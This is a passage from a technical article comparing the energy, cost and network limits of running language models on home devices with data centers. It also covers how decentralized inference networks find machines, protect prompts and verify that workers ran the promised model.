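The researchers also simulated a day of 80 million queries in which software sent easier queries to small models on Macs and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data center. When the software chose correctly 80% of the time, this used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending every query to the large model. As the researchers note, the savings come from using smaller models. A data center could run the same small models for easy queries and save even more by batching. The cost figures use online providers' prices for the small models, so they don't show that running them on home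 devices is cheap.

### What data center operators report

Google has published the most detailed figures from a large AI service. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, gave the energy for a median text prompt to the company's Gemini apps as 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 864 J. The figure includes host computers, idle machines and cooling. SiliconANGLE's *AI’s power drain* (2025) reports that the AI chips themselves account for 58% of it. The figure describes prompts from May 2025, according to Laurent (2026), in *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?*

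Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, cites similar estimates: 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, from Epoch AI. But public estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). Companies usually publish a single typical value, which doesn't show how much more energy long answers take.

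In the Intelligence per Watt study, the iPhone's chip used about 350 J per query to run Qwen3-4B, and the Mac's graphics chip used about 840 J by the study's power reading. The Mac used about as much energy on a 4-billion-parameter model as Google used on a typical Gemini answer, including all overheads. The study's questions were different and probably longer on average, so this comparison doesn't show which is more efficient, but it suggests that a phone running a small model can use less energy than a data center running a large one. Adolf's argument that a home machine is usually the least efficient option per token holds when the home machine and the data center run the same model.

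Data centers are quickly becoming more energy-efficient too. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports that the energy used per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in 12 months.

A device can use more energy idling than answering prompts. A laptop that idles at 15 W uses 360 Wh a day, the same as 1,500 median Gemini prompts. Running a model on a personal device is much more efficient if the owner would have left the device on anyway.

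### What the electricity costs

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3.6 million joules, so the electricity for a million tokens costs:

dollars per million tokens = joules per token ÷ 3.6 × dollars per kWh

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, calculate the electricity cost per token for a network that pays people to run models on their graphics cards. They assume a card that draws 350 W and electricity at $0.08 per kWh. At 100 tokens per second, each token uses 3.5 J, and the electricity for a million tokens costs $0.078. The network pays the owner $0.056 per million tokens, so the owner loses money. If the card handles many requests at once and generates 1,600 tokens per second in total, the electricity costs $0.005 per million tokens and the owner makes a profit.

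Many households pay more than $0.08, so the table also shows the calculation at $0.18, roughly what US households pay, and at $0.40, which is closer to German prices.

| Electricity price | 100 tokens/s | 400 tokens/s | 1,600 tokens/s | Speed needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 per kWh | $0.078 | $0.019 | $0.005 | 139 tokens/s |
| $0.18 per kWh | $0.175 | $0.044 | $0.011 | 313 tokens/s |
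| $0.40 per kWh | $0.389 | $0.097 | $0.024 | 694 tokens/s |

The calculation assumes that the card always draws 350 W. A card serving one request spends much of its time waiting for memory and would probably draw less, so the costs at 100 tokens per second may be somewhat too high. But the table leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the computer.

### Cost per finished task

A cheap token is a poor bargain if the model needs many more of them, or if its work is worse. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports what it costs to run a model on an average task from its index:

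| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | $0.15 | Not given |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | $0.59 | 9.0 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | $3.53 | 38.2 minutes |

These are providers' prices, not the cost of running a model at home. GPT-6 Luna does better work than Inkling 2 Mini for about a quarter of the price per task, even though Inkling 2 Mini is small enough to run on a laptop.

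Most of the cost per task comes from input. Inkling 2 Mini generates about 152,000 tokens per task, which cost less than $0.08 at Thinking Machines' price of $0.50 per million. Input charges must account for the other $0.51. An agent sends its growing record of files and results back to the model at every step, and the provider charges for it each time, though cached text is charged at a tenth of the normal input price. A home device that keeps its KV cache between steps also avoids processing most of this text again, but it needs memory for the cache and must process all new text itself.

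At home, a 350 W card running at 100 tokens per second would write 152,000 tokens in 25 minutes, using less than three cents of electricity at $0.18 per kWh. Prefill would add to this, but the total electricity cost should still be well below the $0.59 a provider charges for the task. It would probably also be below the $0.15 for GPT-6 Luna, though Luna's work would be better.

### Whether idle hardware is free

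People who favor home inference respond to the efficiency figures by arguing that owners have already paid for their devices. A data center operator has to earn back the price of its chips, while a gaming card sits idle for most of the day. Lin and Zhang make this argument and conclude that the extra cost of using an idle card is mostly electricity.

Whether the hardware counts as free depends on why the owner bought it. Suppose a card costs $2,000, lasts four years and writes 100 tokens per second for one user, with electricity at $0.18 per kWh:

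| Why the owner has the card | Hardware per million tokens | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For games, with AI as an extra | $0 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| For AI, running all day | $0.16 | $0.18 | $0.33 |
| For AI, running two hours a day | $1.90 | $0.18 | $2.08 |

Thinking Machines charges $0.50 per million output tokens for Inkling 2 Mini and bills input tokens separately. A gamer who already owns a graphics card can run a similar model for less than that. Someone who buys a card to run AI two hours a day pays about four times the provider's output price per token.

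Heavy use can shorten the life of hardware an owner already has, most obviously phones. Tummalapalli and colleagues project about 400 essays per charge on the iPhone, or roughly 330,000 tokens. If the battery lasts 1,000 charges and costs $100 to replace, battery wear costs about $0.30 per million tokens, compared with about $0.01 for electricity. Plugging the phone in avoids most of the charging cycles, but heat also ages batteries. A desktop card has no battery, but its fans may need replacing sooner.

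Cooling makes less difference. A 350 W card warms a room like a small heater. In summer, an air conditioner might use a third as much electricity as the card to remove that heat, which is less than the overhead the *CLEER Dashboard* assumes for data centers. In winter, the card replaces some of the household's heating.

Using idle hardware makes more financial sense for owners who run their own work than for those who sell capacity to others. The first group avoids paying a provider's full price, while sellers earn only $0.056 per million tokens in Lin and Zhang's example. At US household electricity prices, sellers need more than 300 tokens per second just to cover electricity. At 1,600 tokens per second, they would earn about $0.26 an hour after electricity, or $0.20 after also setting aside money to replace the card. But the card reaches that speed only while the network sends it enough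 requests to batch.

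## Splitting one large model across devices linked by the internet

At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 graphics cards. Very few people own that many, but 44 people with one card each could try to run the model together over the internet. Their main problem would be that internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center. How much this matters depends on how they divide the model and what they use it for.

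### Two ways to divide a model

Pipeline splitting gives each machine a run of consecutive layers. Ten machines could share an 80-layer model by taking eight layers each. They would then produce each token as follows:

1. The first machine converts the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it through layers 1 to 8.
2. It sends the new hidden state to the second machine, which passes it through layers 9 to 16 and sends it on.
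3. The tenth machine finishes layer 80, works out how likely each possible next token is, and picks one.
4. It sends that token back to the first machine, which starts on the next one.

Each machine keeps the weights and KV cache of its own layers, so only the hidden state crosses the link. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the hidden state is 4,096 numbers per token. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam send each number as four bytes, or 16 KB per token, in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). The hidden state of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model has twice as many numbers, so it also takes 16 KB per token if each number is sent as two bytes.

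A careless design can send much more data than necessary. The last machine in Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's system at first returned its score for each of 128,256 possible tokens, about 500 KB every time. They changed it to return only the most likely token and its probability, which take 8 bytes. Over a slow internet relay, this raised the combined speed for two users from 2.8 to 22.9 tokens per second.

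Tensor splitting instead divides every layer among all the machines. Each machine holds a slice of each weight matrix and computes part of the layer's result, and the machines must add their parts together before any of them can continue. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes how to cut the matrices. Where a layer multiplies by two matrices in a row, each machine takes some columns of the first and the matching rows of the second, so it can do both multiplications before exchanging anything. Each layer has two parts that can be split this way, one that draws on earlier text and one that processes the result. The method, introduced in *Megatron-LM* (2019), therefore needs two exchanges per layer to run a model.

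Tensor splitting has a large speed advantage over a pipeline where links are fast. All the machines read their slices of the weights at the same time, so ten machines can approach ten times the speed of one. In a pipeline, only one machine at a time works on a given user's token, so ten machines can hold a larger model but don't read its weights any faster for that user.

### What delay and bandwidth cost

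A link's bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, and its delay is how long the first bit takes to arrive. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 900 GB per second for the links inside an NVL72 rack and 400 Gbit (50 GB) per second for InfiniBand, a common connection between servers. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts home connections at 20 to 500 Mbit per second. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam measured a 6.5 ms round trip for 16 KB on their Wi-Fi network and estimate less than 1 ms on a wired one.

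The table uses figures like these for an 80-layer model split across ten machines. The assumed values are 50 Mbit/s and a 30 ms delay for household internet, and a typical delay of 3 microseconds in the data center.

| Link | Bandwidth | One-way delay | Pipeline: delay per token | Tensor splitting: delay per token | Sending a 10,000-token prompt over one link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an NVL72 rack | 900 GB/s | 0.003 ms | 0.03 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.2 ms |
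| InfiniBand | 50 GB/s | 0.003 ms | 0.03 ms | 0.5 ms | 3 ms |
| Wired home network | 1 Gbit/s | 0.5 ms | 5 ms | 80 ms | 1.3 seconds |
| Wi-Fi | 1 Gbit/s | 3 ms | 30 ms | 0.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Household internet | 50 Mbit/s | 30 ms | 300 ms | 4.8 seconds | 26 seconds |

**Pipeline splitting.** The time a pipeline takes to produce one token is roughly:

time per token = computing time + number of links × (delay + data ÷ bandwidth)

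Each token crosses ten links, counting the return to the first machine, so a delay of 30 ms per link adds up to 300 ms. One user can therefore get at most 3.3 tokens per second, however fast the graphics cards are. Sending 16 KB at 50 Mbit/s adds only 2.6 ms per link, which lowers the maximum to about 3.1 tokens per second, so more bandwidth would hardly help.

Delay is difficult to reduce because light travels only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. Even over a perfectly straight cable, a signal takes about 28 ms to travel from New York to London. Real routes can be much slower. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) linked a local machine to graphics cards in Texas rented from two providers. One provider sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the round trip from 80–100 ms to 200–400 ms. The model generated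 1.2 tokens per second with that provider and 11 to 17 with the other.

Tensor splitting requires two exchanges between devices in each layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 exchanges per token. At 30 ms per exchange, each token would take 4.8 seconds and a 100-token answer would take eight minutes. Chen and colleagues rule out tensor splitting over the internet because of this delay, though their system uses it between graphics cards in the same machine.

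**Reading a long prompt.** Bandwidth matters much more here, because the first machine must send a hidden state for every token in the prompt. At 16 KB each, 10,000 tokens come to 160 MB, which takes 26 seconds to cross one link at 50 Mbit/s. If each machine waited for the whole prompt before passing it on, crossing all nine links would take almost four minutes. The machines can avoid most of this delay by dividing the prompt into pieces and forwarding one piece while they receive the next. Using twenty pieces would cut the total to about 36 seconds. But every machine in the middle uploads as much as it downloads, and many home connections upload much more slowly than they download.

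Sending less precise numbers saves bandwidth. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, halved the data sent by rounding hidden states in small blocks, without a noticeable loss of quality. The rounding method matters, though. When Berenbaum and Venkatachalam rounded the whole hidden state to 8 bits with a single scale, their model answered a question about the capital of France with a numbered list of four cities.

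### Many requests at once

When a pipeline serves one person, each machine is idle nearly all the time. Chen and colleagues estimate that a desktop graphics card takes 1 to 3 ms to compute one layer, so a machine with eight layers might need 10 ms per token. In the ten-machine example, a token then takes 10 × (10 + 30) = 400 ms, and each machine is computing for 10 ms of that time.

Machines that would otherwise sit idle can work on other people's requests. With 40 requests in the pipeline, every machine stays busy and the pipeline produces 100 tokens per second in total, though each user still gets only 2.5 tokens per second. If each user had 10,000 tokens of text and the model's cache were as compact as Qwen3.8-27B's, the caches would take up 2.6 GB per machine, which is manageable.

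The machines can raise total throughput further by batching, until bandwidth becomes the limit. A 50 Mbit/s link carries at most 390 hidden states per second at 16 KB each, so the pipeline can't generate more than 390 tokens per second, however many users it has.

In tests, total speed rose when more than one person used a split model at once. When eight people used Borzunov and colleagues' system over simulated connections with 100 ms round trips, each person's speed was only about 20% lower than a lone user's, so their combined speed was more than six times as high. On Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's two laptops, one user got 16.3 tokens per second, and two users got 29.3 between them.

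Splitting a model across the internet suits work that consists of many separate pieces, such as summarizing an archive or captioning a photo collection. Chen and colleagues designed their system for such jobs, aiming for total output rather than response time. It works poorly for long chains of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it. Qwen3.8-27B writes about 110,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index. At 2.5 tokens per second, a large model that wrote as much would need twelve hours to finish one task. It could do 40 such tasks in the same twelve hours, but each answer would still take the full twelve hours.

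### Writing several tokens per trip

Speculative decoding helps a single user of a pipeline more than it helps someone with one machine, because it reduces trips around the network as well as reads of the weights. The small model that guesses the next tokens can run on the user's own device.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* that if each trip yields k tokens on average, the delay per token is divided by k. With four tokens per trip, the 300 ms delay in the ten-machine example falls to 75 ms, and the maximum speed rises from 3.3 to 13 tokens per second.

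Song and colleagues report answers up to 2.59 times as fast, but they used data center chips linked by InfiniBand, so their test is weak evidence of how the method would perform over home connections. Part of the speedup came from checking unimportant tokens less strictly, so the output can differ from what the large model would have written alone.

Berenbaum and Venkatachalam provide better evidence. They split a 70-billion-parameter Llama model across four small computers in Intel's cloud. The cloud's network blocked the direct connections they wanted, so traffic went through a relay, with a round trip of about 32 ms between machines. Without guessing, the system generated 1.74 tokens per second. With ten guesses per trip, the large model accepted about 65% of them and the speed rose to 5.42 tokens per second. With fifteen, the speed fell to 4.76 because too many of the extra guesses were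 wasted.

When the same researchers tested a smaller model on one machine, it accepted 93% of guesses in code completion but only 50% in creative writing. The guessing method also matters. Cunningham got only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip with a method that reuses word sequences from the model's own intermediate guesses instead of running a second model.

Speculative decoding also increases the amount of data, since the machines must send a hidden state for every guess. For one user with ten guesses, that is 176 KB per trip, which takes 28 ms per link at 50 Mbit/s. For 32 users it is 5.6 MB, which takes 0.9 seconds. Chen and colleagues measured the net effect with 32 requests at a time. Even after their software discarded the least promising 60% of guesses, speculative decoding raised total output by 12.5% at 45 Gbit/s and by 1% at 500 Mbit/s, and cut it by about a fifth at 250 Mbit/s. On home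 connections, speculative decoding is therefore mainly useful for giving a single user faster responses, and it slows bulk work.

In *Speculative Pipeline Decoding*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose keeping every machine in the pipeline busy with successive tokens of a single text. A small module predicts the next token while the previous one is still partway through the layers, using intermediate results from several depths of the model. If the machines were linked by the internet, sending those results to the module would use up some of the time saved.

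### Petals, Parallax and BloomBee

Petals was the first well-known system for running a large model on volunteers' machines. It began in 2022 with BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. Each volunteer's machine holds as many consecutive layers as it can fit, and the user's computer looks for the chain of machines with the least delay. At 16 bits per weight, BLOOM would have needed 44 graphics cards with 8 GB each. Borzunov and colleagues stored the weights at 8 bits, which halved the number of cards and the number of links between them.

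In tests, Petals ran on simulated networks and on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, some of them personal machines and some in university labs. The real network generated 0.83 tokens per second. That is slow, but loading the model piece by piece from one computer's main memory would have given at most 0.18.

In the simulated tests, raising the round-trip time from under 5 ms to 100 ms added about 210 ms per token with 3 servers and 950 ms with 12, or 70 to 80 ms per server. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s had almost no effect.

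*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) added results for Llama 2 70B, which ran at 2.29 tokens per second on three older data center cards with fast links and at 1.57 with 100 ms round trips. The network was not the only limit on Petals' speed. Three A100 chips running BLOOM in a single server reached only 2.46 tokens per second with the software of the time.

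Petals had no overall plan for which machine should hold which layers. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this in two steps. The software first places the layers, using as few machines per copy of the model as possible and keeping each copy within one region. Within a copy, faster cards get more layers, so that no machine slows down the others. Then, for each request, the software finds the quickest path from the first layer to the last, based on the current speed and the delay to other machines that every machine publishes every second or two. The path can combine machines from different copies, which steers requests away from busy machines.

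Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on seven gaming cards in separate data centers, about 10 ms apart, though they describe these machines as volunteer nodes. Running Qwen3-32B, Parallax completed an average of 1.58 times as many requests per second as HexGen, an older system, and up to 3.6 times as many. The response times in the paper, mostly tens of milliseconds, are too short for whole answers over such links, so only the comparison between the two systems is informative. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same planning problem for networks like Petals, in which each machine returns its results to the user's computer, which then sends them to the next machine.

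Chen and colleagues built BloomBee on top of Petals to spend less time sending data. They ran Petals on three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with 32 requests at a time, and found that data transfers took 57% of the total time, compared with 18% in a data center.

BloomBee compresses the hidden states without changing them. Each number has two bytes. The first holds the sign and the rough size, which are similar for many numbers, while the second holds the finer digits and looks almost random. BloomBee separates the two kinds of byte before compressing them. In one test this shrank the data to 46% of its original size, compared with 69% for a standard compressor. In the main experiments the data shrank less, from 416 to 313 KB per link. BloomBee also divides the 32 requests into smaller groups, so a card can compute one group while the processor sends another.

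At 20 Mbit/s, compression alone raised output by 18%, grouping alone by 40%, and the two together by 76%, to 67 tokens per second. Neither helped at 500 Mbit/s. BloomBee also moved the KV caches to main memory, so the model fit on two cards instead of three. This removed one machine and one link, which raised output at 20 Mbit/s by 22%.

None of these systems has published results from a network made up entirely of home connections:

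| Test | Machines | Connection | Model | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues, 2022 | 12 virtual servers | Simulated: 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms round trip | BLOOM 176B | 0.57 |
| Borzunov and colleagues, 2022 | 14 personal and university servers | Real, two continents | BLOOM 176B | 0.83 |
| Tong and colleagues | 7 gaming cards in data centers | Real, about 10 ms | Qwen3-32B | Not given |
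| Chen and colleagues | 3 RTX 5090s in one cluster | Limited to 20 Mbit/s | LLaMA 30B | 2.1 (67 in total) |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 cards in California, New Jersey and Canada | Real, 280–643 Mbit/s | LLaMA 30B | 3.4 (108 in total) |
| Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | 2 laptops | Wi-Fi with a simulated 100 ms delay | Llama 8B | 5.6 (11.2 in total) |
| Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | 4 small computers in Intel's cloud | Real, through a relay | Llama 70B | 5.4 |
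| Cunningham | 1 gaming card and 1 data center card | Real, 80 ms round trip | Mistral 12B | 7.8–8.7 |

The test with 14 servers comes closest to home conditions, but it is four years old. Chen and colleagues' throttled tests understate the effect of delay, because they limited only the bandwidth between machines in the same cluster, where delay is tiny. Some of the models tested also don't need to be split. At 4 bits, the 8-, 12-, 30- and 32-billion-parameter models all fit on one RTX 5090. Only the BLOOM and Llama 70B tests used models too large for that card, and both models are small next to today's largest open-weight models.

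### When a machine leaves

People switch off their computers, start games and lose their connections. When a machine leaves a pipeline, the KV cache for its layers is lost, and the remaining machines can't continue without it.

Petals keeps two records so that it can recover from losing a server. Each server holds the cache for its layers, and the user's computer keeps a copy of every hidden state it has sent to each stage of the pipeline. If a server goes offline, the user's computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the stored hidden states. The new server rebuilds the lost cache from them in one pass, and the other servers keep their own caches.

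In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues compared this method with the simpler methods of restarting after every failure and of storing no cache. They ran a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four cards in one computer and simulated the failures. The table gives the speed in tokens per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Chance that a transfer fails | Start again | No cache | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|
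| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | Not finished after an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Restarting after a failure works so poorly because long texts require many transfers. Generating 1,024 tokens across four stages takes 4,096 transfers. If 1 in 1,000 transfers fails, less than 2% of attempts finish without a failure.

Recovery is slower over home connections. Rebuilding the cache for 10,000 tokens means resending 160 MB, which takes 26 seconds at 50 Mbit/s. If each machine in a ten-machine pipeline left once a day on average, the pipeline would break every 2.4 hours, or about five times during the twelve-hour reasoning task, which is a nuisance but not a serious obstacle.

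However, the replacement must already have the right layers, because downloading 28 GB of weights at 50 Mbit/s takes about 75 minutes. A network therefore needs spare machines for every part of the model, and more total memory than the model takes up. Parallax assigns each new machine to the layers with the least spare capacity, and plans the whole layout again if a departure leaves some layers without a machine.

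### Spreading experts over machines

Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by putting different experts from the same layer on different machines, as data centers routinely do. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to eight selected experts and one that is always on, and the results must come back before the next layer can start, so each of the model's 61 layers requires two exchanges. Zhao and colleagues calculate that InfiniBand would limit this arrangement to 67 tokens per second per user, even if computing took no extra time, and that the faster links of an NVL72 would allow about 1,200.

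Over household links, 122 exchanges at 30 ms each would take 3.7 seconds per token, nearly as long as tensor splitting takes. Placing experts better can reduce the traffic. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) explains that the amount of data depends mainly on how many machines a token visits rather than how many experts it uses, because experts on the same machine can share one copy of the hidden state. *Accelerating Edge Inference for Distributed MoE Models with Latency-Optimized Expert Placement* (2025) found that the time per layer rises sharply with the share of experts that run on another machine, and its method tries to place experts where requests most often need them. But a layer that uses even one distant expert still incurs the full network delay.

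Pipeline splitting avoids this as long as each machine holds all the experts in its layers. A token then crosses one link per machine, no matter how many experts it uses. Sparse models suit this arrangement well because the pool has plenty of memory.

Splitting a model by layer works only if each layer fits on one machine. DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers average 5.5 GB each at 4 bits, so a 16 GB card can hold two. If a model the size of Kimi K3 also had 61 layers, each would average 23 GB, too large for a 16 GB card. Owners of ordinary cards would then have to divide single layers over the internet, with the delay that involves.

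### Where household links are good enough

A larger model needs more machines, and each additional machine adds delay. The speeds in the table are calculated for RTX 5090s with 28 GB each free for weights and a delay of 30 ms between machines. They leave out computing time, so real speeds would be lower.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Cards needed | Delay per token | Maximum speed for one user | With four tokens per trip |
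|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 35 GB | 2 | 60 ms | 17 per second | 67 per second |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 336 GB | 12 | 360 ms | 2.8 per second | 11 per second |
| Kimi K2 | 520 GB | 19 | 570 ms | 1.8 per second | 7 per second |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 50 | 1.5 seconds | 0.7 per second | 2.7 per second |

Household internet links are fast enough for ordinary chat with a model of about 70 billion parameters. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam reached 5.4 tokens per second, about reading speed, on machines weaker than gaming cards. Models the size of DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 might just be usable for short answers, given good guesses and machines that are close together. Kimi K3 would be too slow for conversation.

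Long reasoning and agent work would take too long on all but the smallest of these models. At 2.7 tokens per second, Kimi K3 would need eleven hours to write 110,000 tokens. Someone who wants to run a very large model without a data center could also use a single server. Zhao and colleagues mention one costing about $10,000, with a single consumer graphics card, that runs the whole of DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. That price dates from before memory prices rose. The server is faster than twelve gaming cards in twelve homes could be, even in theory, with four tokens per trip.

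Network delay matters much less when the machines are in the same home or office. With ten machines on a wired network, it adds only about 5 ms per token, so speed depends mostly on the machines themselves. Few households own enough machines to hold the largest models, but a company with a room full of desktop computers might.

Pooling cards over the internet makes most sense for bulk work, because the delay hardly affects total output. But bandwidth limits what each card contributes. At 50 Mbit/s and 16 KB per token, fifty cards running Kimi K3 together could generate at most 390 tokens per second, or about 8 per card. In Lin and Zhang's example, a single card serving many requests on its own generates 1,600 tokens per second. Even for bulk work, pooling is therefore worthwhile only when no model that fits on one card can do the job.

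## How networks of strangers' devices find, pay and check one another

Most bulk work suits networks that send each request to a single machine. But such a network still has to find a machine that is switched on, and its users have to trust a stranger with their text and money. Suppose a shop orders translations of 1,000 product descriptions from a network of home computers running Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits.

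### Finding a machine that is ready

Lin and Zhang's design for an Open Inference Market describes how the market would handle an order, from quote to payment. Each machine owner, or worker, publishes a signed quote listing the hardware, the models it can run, the hours it is available and its price. A server called the gateway tests whether the machine performs as quoted, then matches orders to workers. Machines that already have the right model loaded get priority, since downloading 13.5 GB of weights at 50 Mbit/s takes 36 minutes. Home routers normally block incoming connections, so each worker opens an outgoing connection to a relay, a server that passes the traffic on.

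Mesh LLM, an open-source program, works without a gateway. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, explains that each machine sends its peers details of its models and graphics card, and the peers forward them to others, a method called gossip. A new machine still needs a first contact, which it gets from an invitation code or from public listings on Nostr, an open messaging protocol. The software then runs a request on the user's own machine, sends it to a peer with the model loaded, or splits a large model between several machines. When two machines can't connect directly, their traffic goes through one of two relays that the project runs.

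Home machines also become unavailable when they go to sleep or their owners start a game. Lin and Zhang suggest keeping each model on several machines. If three machines are each available 90% of the time and their absences are unrelated, at least one is available 99.9% of the time. But absences are often related, because neighbors share power cuts and tend to play games in the same evening hours. Lin and Zhang would therefore keep a few dependable machines in reserve. If a worker disappears mid-job, the gateway records the failure and applies a refund rule.

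### Who can read the prompt

Encryption protects the shop's text on its way to the worker, but ordinary inference software needs the plain text, so the machine's owner can usually read it. Lin and Zhang propose sending jobs to home workers only if the sender has agreed that the owner may see the text. This suits product descriptions but not customer emails or unpublished code.

Darkbloom, a network of idle Macs run by the company Eigen Labs, tries to hide prompts from the Macs' owners. Data centers can protect prompts with special hardware, but most people don't own it. According to Christopher's *Eigen Labs Is Turning Idle Macs Into a Private AI Network*, Darkbloom instead copies the system Apple uses to keep Siri requests private. Software on each Mac checks that the hardware is genuine, the security settings are on and nobody has altered the program. It signs the result with a key stored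 in the hardware, and Eigen Labs' server stops sending work to any Mac that fails. According to Darkbloom, only the chosen Mac can decrypt the request, and the operating system prevents the owner from inspecting the program's memory. These are the company's own claims, and the method depends on Apple's security holding up against an owner who has physical access to the machine.

Gaming PCs don't have Apple's security system. The chief executive of Far Labs, a start-up that plans to rent them, told Fast Company Middle East that its machines handle only encrypted prompts. But a machine has to decrypt a prompt before an ordinary model can process it, so privacy depends on how well the software stops the PC's owner from seeing the prompt.

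The device's owner takes a risk too, since a stranger's job could contain malicious code. Tom's Hardware reports in *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* that Far Labs and its rival Evolving Edge isolate each job from the rest of the computer.

### Why answers are hard to check

When the translations come back, the shop can't easily tell which model wrote them. A worker could save electricity and time by running a 4-billion-parameter model and charging for the 27-billion one. Even established companies don't always deliver the model they advertise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies hosting Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time in how they called tools. Customers couldn't see these mismatches, some of which may have been caused by error rather than deceit.

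Bitcoin lets strangers work together because its computing puzzles are hard to solve and very easy to check. An AI model's answer is harder to check, because the obvious way is to run the model again, which takes about as much computation as producing the answer did.

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can also differ when nobody cheats. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. Occasionally the difference changes which token is likeliest, which can change everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same software, always choosing the likeliest token, gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs.

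Repeating a job and comparing the text word for word therefore works only if the hardware and settings are closely controlled. Lin and Zhang sent 16 such requests to BeeNet, a small network modeled on their design, and the answers matched exactly within each model. But every answer came from machines labeled as RTX 4090s, and BeeNet's owners could have been running all of them.

Checking an answer can take less computing than rerunning the whole job. The checker already has the answer, so it can read the prompt and answer together in one prefill pass, which shows what the model would have written at each position. Prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing does. *HadAgent* (2026) proposes having a supervising machine recheck every job this way. That would add a fifth to a third to the computing, and the supervisors would need the right models in memory.

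### Fingerprints, proofs and judges

Workers can also supply evidence along with the answer. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the worker record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations after every 32 tokens:

1. The worker finds the 128 largest of the 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's final hidden state. Rounding disturbs small numbers the most, so the large ones are more reliable.
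2. It packs their positions and values into 258 bytes and sends them with the text.
3. The checker runs the text through the model in one pass, finds the same numbers and compares them.
4. If more than 38 of the 128 differ in rough size, the checker rejects the answer. It also rejects it if the finer digits differ too much.

In tests on two kinds of graphics card and several versions of the software, honest runs differed in at most 28 of the 128. Using a different model changed at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67.

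The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. Someone can cheat by generating the answer with a small model, then running it once through the large one to get valid fingerprints. This saves work because a model processes existing text faster than it generates new text. Karvonen and colleagues add that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to catch quantization, which is the most tempting shortcut for someone whose device has too little memory.

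Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes the first loophole. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the worker and the checker agree on the random numbers in advance. An honest worker then picks the same token as the checker more than 98% of the time, and when it doesn't, its choice is usually a near miss. The checker averages the size of the misses. With 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish a 4-bit model from the 16-bit one the customer had ordered.

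Mixed hardware makes deviations harder to detect. With one mixture-of-experts model, normal variation between two Nvidia data-center chips was large enough to hide the smallest deviations in the test. Running the same model with different inference software changed the results about as much as compressing the KV cache would. The researchers tested only data-center chips, whereas a home network might include Macs and several generations of gaming cards.

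Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust anyone. The worker produces a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed calculation, and others can check the proof without repeating the inference. But for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, Ong and colleagues put the computing time of one such system at almost 1,800 seconds per token, or about 41 days for a 2,000-token answer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) still describes proofs for language models as taking minutes per query and requiring a lot of extra computing.

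Some networks judge the answer instead of the calculation. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) describes a version in which separate evaluators score the answers and the scores determine each worker's pay. WWW.Serve, a prototype network described by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), sends a small share of requests to two workers, and other machines on the network judge which answer is better. The winner and the judges earn credits, and the loser forfeits some of the credits it staked.

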